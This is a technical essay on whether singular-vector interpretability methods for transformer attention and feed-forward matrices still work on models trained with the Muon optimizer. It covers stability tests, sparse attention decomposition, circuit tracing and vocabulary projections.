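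In an attention head, a group's total contribution to a score can be stable even when the split between its terms is arbitrary. If the singular values in the group are equal, the sum of σᵢ(uᵢ·x)(vᵢ·y) over the group is the same for every valid choice of singular vectors, but a single term can be large under one choice and zero under another. A researcher could safely say that the group raises a token's score, but not that its third direction does.

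### Facts stored with equal strength

A simple model of memory shows how this could mislead someone reading meaning from the vectors. A *linear associative memory* stores each fact as a key vector sᵢ, which represents the question, and a value vector oᵢ, which represents the answer:

W = c₁o₁s₁ᵀ + c₂o₂s₂ᵀ + …

Suppose the keys are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the values. Then W turns the key sᵢ into cᵢoᵢ, with no interference from the other facts, and the sum has the form of an SVD.

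Suppose the three facts are that the capital of France is Paris, that of Japan is Tokyo and that of Egypt is Cairo. If their strengths are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the singular values are distinct, so the SVD must return the three facts in order of strength, up to sign. If each strength is one third, the matrix still maps each country to its capital, but the SVD may return the output direction (Paris + Tokyo + Cairo)/√3, or (Paris − Tokyo)/√2. Someone who translated these directions into words might conclude that the matrix has a general direction for capital cities, or one that contrasts Europe with Asia. Both interpretations sound plausible, but they would result from the SVD routine's arbitrary choice of directions.

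In this model, Wang and colleagues found that Muon strengthens all the facts at nearly the same rate. Their theorem assumes perpendicular keys and values, a starting matrix of zero, no momentum, and two classes of facts, common and rare. With K facts, each update adds the sum of the outer products oᵢsᵢᵀ, plus corrections that are of order 1/K in each entry when the matrix is written in the facts' own coordinates. Those small corrections determine which mixtures the SVD returns.

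The SVD separates facts somewhat better after plain gradient descent than after Muon. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a fifth of the facts account for 80% of the data, so each common fact is 16 times as frequent as each rare one. After the first gradient-descent step, most of the singular values fall into two clusters, with the values in one 16 times as large as those in the other, so the SVD can separate common facts from rare ones. It can't separate facts within either class, because they are equally frequent and so have equal singular values. After Muon's first step, all the non-zero singular values are equal, so the SVD can't even separate common facts from rare ones.

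The assumption of perpendicular vectors is strong. Wang and colleagues support it by extracting the vectors for 3,000 facts from five layers of Llama 3 8B, where the average angles were close to 90 degrees. But unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and small overlaps can add up over thousands of facts. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) points out that the assumption also limits the matrix to storing no more facts than it has dimensions. A matrix that stores more has too few singular vectors for its SVD to return the facts one by one, whichever optimizer trained it. The example therefore shows that equal strengths are enough to hide the facts from an SVD, but not that unequal strengths are enough to reveal them in a real model.

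### How large the gaps are compared with a training step

A gap between singular values is large or small only relative to some change in the weights. One natural choice is the change from a single training step, since an interpretation shouldn't depend on whether training stopped at step 100,000 or 100,001.

Suppose a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has singular values spread evenly from 0 to 1.28, roughly the range for a matrix of random entries with standard deviation 0.02. Neighboring values are then about 0.00125 apart. With Moonshot's scaling and a learning rate of 0.0003, the singular values of a Muon step are about 0.0003 × 0.2 × √1,024 ≈ 0.0019. Because the step is larger than the gap, Wedin's theorem does not guarantee that any individual singular direction stays close to where it was, even after one step.

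The typical effect is much milder. If the step's directions are random relative to the matrix's own, the entry linking any two singular directions is only about 0.00006, and mixing with all the neighbours adds up to a rotation of about 3.5 degrees. A hundred such independent steps would turn the vector by tens of degrees. Real steps are neither random nor independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that directions in the crowded middle of a spectrum don't last long during training. A single step barely rotates a top direction with a gap of 1, because the gap is more than 500 times the size of the step.

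Singular values are crowded under AdamW as well as Muon. In GPT-2-small, the largest singular value is 3.4 times the root-mean-square value under AdamW and 2.6 times under Muon, so the average gap among 768 singular values is at most about 0.44% of the root-mean-square value under AdamW and 0.34% under Muon. Most neighbouring values in a whole matrix are therefore very close under either optimizer, and an interpretability researcher would mainly lose the wider gaps at the top under Muon. In an attention head with 64 non-zero singular values, the gaps would be about 16 times as wide as those of the 1,024-dimensional matrix over the same range.

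Researchers applied SVD to the OV matrices of GPT-2-medium, which predates Muon, and published a plot in which nearly all of one head's singular values seemed to be either about 10 or about 0. A reader objected that vectors with such similar singular values are probably mixed together, and that only their span is well defined. One of the researchers agreed with the principle but replied that the plot was misleading because it ran past the 64th singular value, where a sudden drop dominated the logarithmic axis. A plot of only the first 64 showed them decaying roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and no two neighbouring values seemed close enough for their vectors to mix.

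The reply is convincing for the largest singular values but less so for the smallest. If the largest value is about 10, an exponential decay to 0.6 makes each value about 4% smaller than the one before. The gap between adjacent values is then roughly 0.4 at the top but less than 0.03 at the bottom, so the same change to the matrix would rotate the last directions far more than the first. Comparing the gaps with a particular amount of noise would settle the matter, but neither side did this.

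*No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) tests how much sampling noise changes the top singular directions, though for gradients instead of weights. Some memory-saving optimizers project each gradient onto its top singular directions and periodically recompute those directions. Thomas split a batch of training data in half at one step of training a 160-million-parameter model, computed the top 128 directions of each half's gradient, and measured the distance between the two subspaces. It was 0.725, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means perpendicular. Subspaces computed a full refresh interval apart differed by 0.742, so most of the apparent movement was sampling noise. Two unrelated random subspaces of the same size, a sixth of the available dimensions, would score about 0.80.

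On average, only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible between the two halves, because there was no gap in the singular values around the 128th. Each value there was only about 0.5% larger than the next. Averaging more gradients didn't create a gap, because the tail of the spectrum contained real signal as well as noise. The same method of measurement applies to weights, but the figure of 39 doesn't, because weights accumulate over many steps and should be more stable than the gradient of one batch.

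### Testing whether a direction is stable

The simplest test is to compare singular vectors between adjacent checkpoints. Flipping the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together doesn't change the matrix, so the signs should be aligned first. Zhu and colleagues do this by flipping both vectors whenever the two versions of uᵢ point in opposite directions. Two singular values can also swap places, so each vector should be matched to its best counterpart in the other checkpoint rather than by position.

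Zhu and colleagues found that comparing singular vectors position by position works in some settings and fails in others. Vectors at the same position rotated only slightly after reinforcement learning, but many were nearly perpendicular to the originals after supervised fine-tuning. They use these comparisons only as a sanity check and base their formal claims on whole subspaces, at cut-offs where the gap between singular values is greater than zero.

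Comparing checkpoints has a weakness near the end of training. The learning rate is often close to zero by then, so the weights barely change and almost any direction appears stable. A second test avoids this by adding random noise to the final weights. For a Muon-trained matrix, a suitable choice is a random semi-orthogonal matrix multiplied by 0.2·√max(m, n) and the peak learning rate, which has the size of one full step. One then recomputes the SVD for a few dozen random draws and records the average absolute cosine between the old and new vectors. For a QK matrix, the noise should go into W_Q and W_K separately. To first order, the product then changes by

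ΔW_QᵀW_K + W_QᵀΔW_K

so large query weights amplify noise in the keys, and vice versa.

Two unrelated unit vectors in d dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.8/√d. Small changes leave a head's singular vectors in almost the same 64-dimensional subspace, so the chance baseline for comparing these vectors before and after a change is about 0.10, rather than the 0.03 expected across the full width of 768.

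If individual vectors fail these tests, the next step is to compare groups of vectors using *principal angles*. If the columns of V are the k vectors of one group and the columns of V̂ are those of the other, the k principal angles are the inverse cosines of the singular values of V̂ᵀV. The angles are all zero when the two groups span the same subspace. If the angles are small but the cosines between individual vectors are low, the subspace is stable but its individual vectors are not, so only the subspace is worth interpreting. If the angles are large, the subspace itself has changed.

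Reporting all the angles is more informative than reporting only an average. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares the top ten output directions of the weight changes produced by different fine-tuning methods, across 144 attention modules. For supervised fine-tuning and a related method called RFT, the median smallest angle was 6.7 degrees and the median largest was 36 degrees, so the two methods clearly share some directions, but not all ten. For supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which trains on preferences between answers, the medians were 54.6 and 90 degrees. The largest angle depends heavily on how many directions are included. If the tenth and eleventh singular values are close, a large angle may only mean that their directions have mixed. Ending the group at a wider gap between singular values would show whether the disagreement is real.

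The gaps between singular values give a quick first check of which directions are stable. If a top direction's gap is ten times ‖E‖, the norm of the change, Wedin's theorem limits its rotation to about 6.4 degrees, whatever form the change takes. A direction further down the list needs a wide gap both above and below it. A direction that fails this check may still be stable, because the theorem bounds the worst case, so the noise test is worth running on it.

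### Flatter spectra with clear gaps

A flatter spectrum does not always make the top directions arbitrary. The matrix with energy shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 looks nearly flat by effective rank, but its singular values are 0.63, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.32. The smallest gap between them is about 0.08, so a change with ‖E‖ = 0.001 can turn the top direction by at most 0.7 degrees. Conversely, a matrix with singular values 10, 10, 1 and 1 is dominated by two directions, and neither of them is identifiable on its own.

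A Muon-trained head with a moderately flatter spectrum can therefore have top singular vectors as identifiable as an AdamW-trained head's, as long as each leading singular value is well separated from the others. The published comparisons of the two optimizers use stable rank and effective rank, which don't measure these gaps, so they can't show how often this happens. A direction that passes every stability test is only a reproducible property of the matrix. Testing whether it also corresponds to a feature the model uses requires looking at the model's activations.

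## Reading query-key circuits from singular vectors

An attention head's score for two tokens is a sum with one term for each singular direction of the head's QK matrix. When a few terms supply most of the sum, their directions are good candidates for the features that made the head attend. Several groups have traced circuits this way, and *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) tries to explain why it works. The paper studies toy models trained with AdamW and two language models that predate Muon, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. Whether the method also works on models trained with Muon depends on which parts of the explanation need well-separated singular values.

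### Splitting a score into singular terms

A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a token that scores 12 gets no extra attention if every other token also scores 12. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella therefore work with *relative attention*, a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. Let x be the attending token's vector, y the vector of the token it attends to, and ȳ the average of the other tokens' vectors. The relative attention on y is

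σ₁(u₁·x)(v₁·(y − ȳ)) + σ₂(u₂·x)(v₂·(y − ȳ)) + …

and it is positive whenever y gets more than an equal share of the head's attention. *Sparse attention decomposition* is the finding that a few of these terms usually account for most of the total.

They measure sparsity in two ways. One is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the relative attention. This count is generous when terms cancel: if the terms are 4, 3, −2 and −3, the total is 2 and the first term alone exceeds it, although all four are large. The other measure, for terms c₁, …, cₙ, is

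S = (mean of |cᵢ|)² / (mean of cᵢ²)

S equals 1 when all the terms have the same size and 1/n when only one is non-zero. Because S uses absolute values, cancellation can't make a head look sparse.

### Why singular vectors can match features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Franco, Loughridge and Crovella built a toy model in which they could observe both features and singular vectors. Each feature is a learned direction, and each token vector is a sum of randomly chosen features with random strengths. An autoencoder learns to recover those strengths from the token vector, which penalizes features that overlap. One attention head learns to match target scores, which specify how much each pair of features, one in the attending token and one in the attended token, should add to the score. Training adjusts the features and the head together.

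In the simplest run, 20 features share 10 dimensions and only one pair of features is relevant to the head. After training, the QK matrix has a single large singular value. The corresponding left singular vector points along the first feature of the pair, and the right singular vector points along the second. Training also makes both features perpendicular to the other 18. This match between singular vectors and the features a head uses is called *singular vector–feature alignment*.

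Their Theorem 1 explains the result for one pair (x₁, y₁). Put all the features that can occur in the attending token into the columns of a matrix X, put those of the attended token into Y, and let Σ_X = XXᵀ and Σ_Y = YYᵀ. The theorem takes the target attention to come from the matrix

M* = α(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

and proves that M* is the only QK matrix that minimizes the attention loss. It has rank one, and its singular vectors are the *whitened* features Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁, up to length. Whitening shrinks a feature's component along directions that many other features share, which makes the result a more selective detector. If the features spread evenly in all directions, whitening changes only their length, and the singular vectors match the features exactly.

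The theorem establishes uniqueness, because its proof shows that two QK matrices that produce the same attention on every input must be identical. The target's rank-one form is an assumption, so the theorem doesn't show that training prefers simple matrices. No step of the proof relies on that assumption, so the same argument covers a target with many feature pairs, provided the head has enough dimensions. It also holds for any optimizer. If Muon and AdamW both minimized this loss completely, with the features held fixed, they would arrive at the same matrix.

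To test several pairs at once, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella trained a model with 100 features in 50 dimensions and gave 20 pairs target scores from 26 down to 7, in steps of 1. All 40 features aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the targets. A smaller run with four pairs shows how the alignment develops. The singular vector for the strongest pair settled at around step 1,500 of 10,000. The next one moved until about step 4,000, and then its feature abruptly shifted towards a direction perpendicular to the first. Their Theorem 3 explains that shift, assuming the first singular value is strictly larger than the second.

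Alignment persisted across changes to the number of features, the head dimension, the context length, the balance between the two losses and the random seed. It also persisted with rotary position encoding in a preliminary experiment. It failed when each feature appeared in less than about 4% of tokens, because the relevant pairs then rarely occurred together.

The evidence is weaker for features that don't spread evenly. They measured how far GPT-2's feature covariance departs from an even spread, using the learned directions of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary) as stand-ins for the features. The departure was between 10 and 55 depending on the layer, where zero is perfectly even. Their theorem on approximate alignment only limits the error for departures below about 0.11, so they tested larger ones in the toy model.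 They froze its features, stretched them along one random direction by amounts covering most of GPT-2's range, and trained only the head. Even near the top of that range, the mean cosine between features and their best-matching singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

That number should be compared with a baseline of about 0.61, the average score for a random set of ten perpendicular vectors. The head has ten singular vectors on each side in a ten-dimensional space, and each feature's score is its cosine with whichever vector fits best. Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ_X to undo the whitening improved the alignment considerably, as Theorem 1 predicts. But at the strongest stretch, a typical feature already has a cosine of about 0.92 with the stretched direction, and multiplying by Σ_X pulls almost any vector towards that direction. Features can therefore score highly in this test without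 each having its own singular vector.

They also gave the head more feature pairs than it has dimensions, for example up to ten pairs in a five-dimensional head, again with declining targets. The pairs with the lowest targets all ended up on the singular vector with the smallest singular value, while each stronger pair kept its own vector. The head can't distinguish pairs that share a vector, and it can match a feature from one pair with a feature from another.

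### Evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia

In a real model, attention should decompose sparsely. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella tested this prediction on indirect object identification, a task in which one of two people named in a sentence gives something away and the model must name the recipient. For Pythia-160M, they used one prompt and followed twelve heads that earlier work had linked to the task through 130 training checkpoints. For GPT-2, they averaged over 128 prompts.

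One to four singular directions were typically enough to rebuild the relative attention in the Pythia heads, and the number fell during training. A few directions were also enough for most GPT-2 heads. Some Pythia heads never became very sparse, possibly because they respond to more features at once.

A few large singular values could make any head look sparse, regardless of what its directions mean. To rule this out, they randomly rotated the singular vectors, kept the singular values, and recomputed S. S then no longer fell during training. This *rotation control* is the strongest part of their evidence because it shows that the sparsity depends on the particular directions, not on the singular values alone. The control covers only heads that researchers had already singled out for one task.

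The largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. Each direction's contribution is its singular value multiplied by the two tokens' projections, so large projections can outweigh a small singular value. Suppose the first direction has a singular value of 10 and projections of 0.1 and 0.1, while the sixtieth has a singular value of 0.5 and projections of 3 and 4. The first contributes 0.1 and the sixtieth contributes 6.

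*SVD-Attention* (Sanyal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common case in which a large singular value is irrelevant because every token has the same projection onto its direction. The direction then adds the same amount to every attention score, and the softmax removes it. With rotary encoding, it instead adds a bias that depends only on the distance between tokens. The paper ranks directions by σᵢ multiplied by the geometric mean of the variances of the query-side and key-side projections, so a direction along which tokens never differ is given a value of zero.

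A large singular value is therefore a poor criterion for importance under any optimizer. This matters for studies that interpret only the top directions. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. Some of these directions do matter. In one head, the second QK pair matched holiday-related words such as "pumpkin" with seasonal events such as "Halloween", and setting its singular value to zero weakened that attention. But many vectors received an interpretation score of zero, and Cho and colleagues warn that such automated descriptions can look convincing even for random directions. Each head has 64 directions, and the ones that contribute most to the attention score for a given token pair may be among the 61 they did not describe.

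This is partly reassuring for Muon, because a researcher who selects directions by their contribution to a score doesn't need the top singular value to stand out. But the method still treats each direction as a unit, and a direction is well defined only if the gaps between its singular value and the neighboring ones are wide enough. Nobody has reported those gaps for the heads in which small singular values dominate.

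### Tracing circuits for a single prompt

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) turns the decomposition into an automatic tracing method called ACC++, which starts from a head that attends strongly from one token to another.

1. Write the attending token's vector as the sum of what each earlier component (embedding, attention head or feed-forward block) added to it.
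2. Project each of these outputs onto each left singular vector of the head's QK matrix. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight after the softmax.
4. Remove the strongest candidates one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the attention.

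ACC++ applies the same procedure to the attended token, using the right singular vectors. It then repeats the process for each earlier head it has found to build a graph of the circuit for one prompt. This requires only one pass through the model. For models with rotary encoding, ACC++ applies the rotation to the token vectors, so each head keeps a single QK matrix for all distances between tokens.

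The average graph for indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B had 87 components and 215 connections, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the previous version of the method. Most signals used a single singular direction. The graphs also showed differences that averaging over prompts would hide. GPT-2's circuit changes with the order of the two names, while Pythia's is more sensitive to small changes in wording. When the same task appears in different languages, the models reuse components but often send different signals between them.

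Franco, Rohr and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal and then judge whether the description fitted contexts where the signal was strong better than it fitted random contexts. By this criterion, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. This is a fairly weak test, since a description only has to do reliably better than chance.

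All three models predate Muon. If two singular directions mixed in a Muon-trained head, a feature that would otherwise lie along one of them would appear as two candidates for the same component. ACC++ would probably have to remove more candidates to reduce the attention, so the graph would have more connections and each description would cover a blend of features. The causal claim would still hold, because removing the listed signals would still stop the head from attending. A rise in the number of directions per signal would be an early sign of this mixing.

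### Equal targets and what Muon might change

In the 20-pair experiment, each target differs from the next by one, and this is where the gaps between the singular values come from. Suppose all 20 targets were 16.5 instead, and the features were perpendicular unit vectors. The QK matrix would be

M = 16.5(x₁y₁ᵀ + x₂y₂ᵀ + … + x₂₀y₂₀ᵀ)

with 20 equal singular values. As with the equally strong facts about capitals, the SVD could return any common rotation of the 20 pairs, so none of the singular vectors would need to resemble a feature, even though the head would attend exactly as intended.

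The decomposition would also stop being sparse. For two tokens that contain only the first pair of features, aligned singular vectors give one term of 16.5 and nineteen zeros, so S is 0.05. Randomly rotated vectors spread the 16.5 over all 20 terms, and S is typically about 0.37.

In a trained model, small differences in the features' lengths and overlaps would break the tie and determine which directions the SVD returns.

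Franco, Loughridge and Crovella didn't test this case. Every experiment they report with more than one pair uses distinct targets, including the runs with more pairs than dimensions, the robustness checks and the stretching test. The last two use targets of 24, 21, 18 and 15. They name AdamW as the toy model's optimizer and report no run with Muon or plain gradient descent.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) come closest to an equal-target experiment in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They trained a head to find the one item in a list whose hidden variables match those of a selector. Each variable has several independent coordinates that count equally. To locate a variable, they average the product of queries and keys over cases where it matches, subtract the average over cases where it doesn't, and take the SVD of the difference. This method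 recovered the right number of dimensions whenever the head had enough dimensions for both variables. Swapping two items' coordinates in the recovered subspaces moved the attention from one item to the other.

When the heads had enough dimensions, they handled each coordinate separately. Features of equal importance can evidently form in a trained head, and the method of Lee and colleagues finds the subspace they share without ranking them. Lee and colleagues didn't examine whether the singular vectors of the QK matrix itself pointed along individual coordinates, and linear algebra gives no reason to expect this.

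The targets in these toy models come from the task, so Muon doesn't make them equal. The optimizer matters when training stops short of the minimum, or when the loss barely depends on some part of the matrix. Both are likely in attention. A token whose score before softmax is 10 higher than its only competitor's already gets more than 99.99% of the attention. Raising that lead to 15 changes the loss very little, so the loss hardly constrains how far apart the strongest singular values end up.

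Dragutinović and colleagues have a theory of how singular directions develop during training, though it covers two-layer linear networks, not attention. Gradient descent learns the singular directions of such a network one after another, strongest first. A simplified Muon strengthens them all at the same speed, so a direction with target strength s takes time proportional to √s to learn, and the weakest finish first. The QK matrix is also a product of two trained matrices, so one can apply the result to the 20 targets as a thought experiment. About 80% of the way through training, the ten weaker pairs would have reached their targets of 7 to 16, while the ten stronger ones would still be tied at 16.5.

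If real heads behaved like this, the top singular directions of a Muon-trained head would be the last to become identifiable, whereas in the AdamW toy model they were the first. The theory assumes squared error, exact orthogonalization and no momentum, and it compares against gradient descent, not Adam. It is therefore only a reason to run the experiment with Muon.

Measurements on real models fit a milder version of the concern. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) shows a contrast between Muon and AdamW in a half-billion-parameter LLaMA model, similar to the one Qu and colleagues found in NanoChat. Both comparisons used whole query and key matrices, not QK products.

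A flatter QK spectrum would also affect methods that use the spectrum's shape directly. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) treats a concentrated QK spectrum as a sign that a head attends to relevant content anywhere in the context, and a diffuse one as a sign that it attends mostly to the first few and most recent tokens. If Muon makes every head's spectrum more diffuse, a cut-off chosen on AdamW-trained models would put too many heads in the diffuse group, so ranking the heads within one model would be safer.

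### What QK-Clip does to a head's spectrum

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) introduced QK-Clip, the weight rescaling that Motif 3's developers also use, after attention scores rose above 1,000 in a test run that trained a 53-billion-parameter model with plain Muon. The team found that such growth happens more often with Muon than with AdamW. Normalizing the queries and keys is a common remedy, but it doesn't suit Kimi K2's attention design, which never computes the full keys during inference.

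After each training step, QK-Clip takes each head's largest score in the current batch, S_max. If S_max exceeds a threshold τ, which is 100 for Kimi K2, QK-Clip shrinks the head's weights so that its scores are multiplied by γ = τ/S_max. In an ordinary head, it does this by multiplying both the query and key weights by √γ.

In Kimi K2, each head's attention score is the sum of a content part and a rotary part, and all the heads in a layer share one rotary key. QK-Clip multiplies a head's content query and content key weights by √γ each and its rotary query weights by γ. It leaves the shared rotary key unchanged so that the other heads aren't affected. Both parts of the score are therefore scaled by γ, and the head's whole QK matrix M becomes γM at every distance between tokens. So even in this design, a clip can't by itself change the singular directions or flatten the spectrum.

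A clip makes the singular directions slightly easier to move at the next step, because Muon's steps don't shrink with the weights. In an ordinary head with γ = 0.8, the gaps between singular values fall to 80% of their size, while the effect of the next step on the QK matrix falls only to about 89%. Frequent clipping could also gradually change the spectrum by shrinking old weights relative to new updates. The effect on Kimi K2 was probably limited, because the Kimi Team saw runaway scores in only a small subset of heads, and the largest score in the model dropped to a stable range after about 30% of training.

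### A direct test

A first test on the toy model needs only four runs, one for each combination of targets (declining or equal) and optimizer (AdamW or Muon). From linear algebra, we expect equal targets to leave the individual vectors unaligned under both optimizers, even where the subspaces are right. With declining targets, the vectors should align under both optimizers if training runs long enough, and checkpoints saved during training would show whether Muon separates the strongest pairs last.

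A researcher could test this in language models by repeating the decomposition and its rotation control on a matched pair of models, such as the two NanoChat models of Qu and colleagues or the GPT-2-small models that Liu, Wang and Zhang trained with each optimizer. The same behavior may depend on different heads in the two models, so the researcher would have to locate the relevant heads in each model separately. Heads with simple functions, such as attending to the previous token, are a sensible place to start, because small models may not be able to identify indirect objects at all.

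It also matters whether Muon orthogonalized the updates to the full attention matrices or to smaller groups of heads. *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* (2026) reports that the developers of GLM-5 orthogonalize each head's block of the attention weights separately, and that a recent record in a public GPT-2 training contest came from orthogonalizing queries and keys in pairs of heads. In the paper's GPT-2 Small runs, orthogonalizing each head separately lowered the loss faster at first, but orthogonalizing the full matrix did better later. Treating each head separately makes the updates within a head as even as possible, so a model trained that way would be the hardest case for singular-vector methods.

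Each model should be compared with its own rotation control, because a flatter spectrum raises S even when the directions are meaningless. For random directions, S is roughly 0.41 times the squared ratio of the spectrum's mean to its root mean square. With the ratios reported for whole GPT-2-small matrices, S would be about 0.28 under AdamW and 0.31 under Muon. If the Muon model's actual S is as far below its control as the AdamW model's is, the alignment found under AdamW is also present under Muon.

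If the difference is smaller, the Muon-trained heads may respond to more features at once, or they may respond to the same number along directions that the SVD has mixed. A second control can help distinguish these cases by applying the same random rotation to the left and right singular vectors of a group of directions with nearly equal singular values. This hardly changes the QK matrix, so the head attends almost exactly as before. If the original vectors give a clearly sparser decomposition than the rotated ones, the individual vectors are meaningful despite the small gaps between their singular values. If the rotated vectors give an equally sparse decomposition, and the group still accounts for most of the score, only the group's subspace is worth interpreting.

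## Reading output-value and feed-forward matrices through the vocabulary

OV matrices and feed-forward layers both write to the residual stream, which the unembedding turns into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A researcher can apply the unembedding to any direction these matrices write and list the words that score highest. In GPT-2, many singular directions give lists with an obvious theme, such as newspapers or fire. The value, output and feed-forward matrices account for nearly all of Muon's advantage in loss, so Muon seems most likely to change what singular directions mean in these matrices.

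### From a singular vector to a list of words

A head's OV matrix has the singular value decomposition M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where each uᵢ is a direction the head writes. The *vocabulary projection* of uᵢ is the set of scores w_t·uᵢ, one for each token t, where w_t is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. To interpret uᵢ, a researcher judges whether the ten or twenty highest-scoring tokens share a meaning. This takes seconds and requires no input text.

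A feed-forward layer has an input matrix, which maps the residual stream to the activations of several thousand neurons, and an output matrix, which maps those activations back to the residual stream. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron in between, so the two matrices don't combine into a single product as W_O and W_V do. Researchers decompose each matrix separately and project only the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream, which are the vᵢ of the input matrix and the uᵢ of the output matrix. Projecting a vᵢ assumes that words are represented along the same directions at the layer's input as at the model's output. This is more plausible in GPT-2 than in many models, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

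Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, every direction gives two lists of tokens, one from each end. Only running the model on real text can show which end it uses. The projection also ignores everything between the matrix and the output, including any later layers that transform what the head wrote.

### The first results in GPT-2

The 2022 study that included the GPT-2-medium plot discussed earlier introduced this procedure. In one head of layer 22, successive singular vectors gave lists of tokens related to writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head had directions for fire and for ice. The first singular vector was often uninformative, giving only very common or very rare tokens.

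To measure how often the lists made sense, the researchers labelled 40 directions in each of the 24 feed-forward input matrices by hand, 960 in all. They counted a direction as interpretable if about 70–80% of its tokens fitted one theme. The share of interpretable directions was higher in deeper layers. Within a matrix, the first direction was usually not interpretable, the next ones were the most interpretable, and interpretability then declined.

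They also had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of the feed-forward matrices in three sizes of GPT-2, with a second prompt to check each label. About 40–50% of directions passed in early layers and 80–90% in later ones. Unlike the hand labels, GPT-3's labels showed no decline over the 30 directions. GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and the checking prompt only partly corrected this.

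Deleting a direction gave some causal evidence. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", subtracting the "fire" term from its OV matrix lowered the probability of "fire" much more than subtracting other terms did. Subtracting the "ice" term raised that probability. Such edits rarely changed the model's overall behavior, probably because other layers perform similar functions.

Readers raised several objections besides the one about mixed singular vectors. One pointed out that search engineers have long applied SVD to tables of which words occur in which documents, and that this also gives themed word lists. A coherent list may only reflect which words tend to occur together, and not be evidence that the layer processes meaning. Another noted that a matrix can't have more singular directions than dimensions, so if a model stores more features than that, along directions that aren't perpendicular,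 SVD can't return them all. The researchers accepted this, but thought a singular direction might still be a useful average of related features.

### Random directions in the same subspace

As a control, the researchers applied the procedure to random Gaussian matrices and found no themes. This rules out that the unembedding makes every direction look meaningful, but it doesn't show that the singular directions are better than other directions the same head could write.

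A GPT-2 head writes only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. If that whole subspace relates to publishing, almost any direction in it may give a list of publishing-related tokens. The 2022 study describes such heads, where the whole head has one broad topic and each singular vector seems to correspond to one aspect of it.

The effect follows from a short calculation. Let p_t be the projection of w_t onto a k-dimensional subspace. For a random unit direction in the subspace, the score of token t has mean zero and standard deviation ‖p_t‖/√k. The tokens with the longest projections therefore tend to appear at one end or the other of most random lists. If those tokens share a theme, many of the lists will have that theme. Variants such as "fire" and "Fire" tend to have similar unembedding rows, so they appear together for any direction.

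A better baseline replaces the head's output directions with randomly rotated ones that span the same subspace. The researcher makes token lists from both sets, shuffles them and has a judge rate their coherence without knowing which set each list came from. If 75% of the singular lists pass and only 30% of the rotated ones do, the singular directions are easier to interpret than random directions in the same subspace. If 70% of the rotated lists also pass, nearly all the coherence comes from the subspace.

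One head provides too little data for this comparison. With 64 lists of each kind and pass rates near 75%, chance alone produces differences of up to about 15 percentage points. Pooling the 16 heads of a GPT-2-medium layer reduces this to about four points, if the lists are independent.

### Where token lists predict the output

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, measured how well token lists predict a direction's real effect in Gemma-2-2B. They added a multiple of each direction to the residual stream, recorded how every token's score changed, and computed the rank correlation between these changes and the direction's vocabulary projection. They took their directions from blocks of columns of the attention and feed-forward output matrices, not from whole matrices.

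| Layers (of 0–25) | Feed-forward output | Attention output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In the last layer, little computation remains between the direction and the output, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed. In early feed-forward layers, the token list gives practically no information about what the direction does. This fits the 2022 finding that lists make less sense in early layers, and suggests that those directions may have functions a list of words can't express. The paper's summary result, that every matrix passes its tests, is less informative because a correlation of 0.05 is enough to pass the steering test.

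Manvi and Tajreen also measured how much of a layer's output on real text lies along each direction. In the feed-forward output matrix of layer 12, directions from column blocks captured on average 12.2 percentage points more of the output's energy than random directions, while whole-matrix singular directions captured 1.5 points more. They conclude that column blocks give better directions, but the whole-matrix directions are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 100%. With the default settings there are 36 of them, so their average can't exceed 2.8%. The block directions can exceed that limit only because they overlap and capture the same output repeatedly.

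Read this way, the whole-matrix result supports the use of singular directions. The 36 directions are perpendicular, so their shares, which average 1.5%, add up to 54% of what the layer writes, even though the layer has 2,304 directions. Unlike reading a token list, this measurement requires no subjective judgment, and one could repeat it unchanged on a Muon-trained model.

In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) also decompose the feed-forward matrices of GPT-2-family models. They treat each singular term as a unit in which one vector detects an input pattern and the other determines the output, and they measure each unit's direct contribution to a prediction. Their method finds the dominant units orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train an auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder. A direct contribution doesn't include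 what later layers do with the output, so in early layers it probably has the same weakness as a token list.

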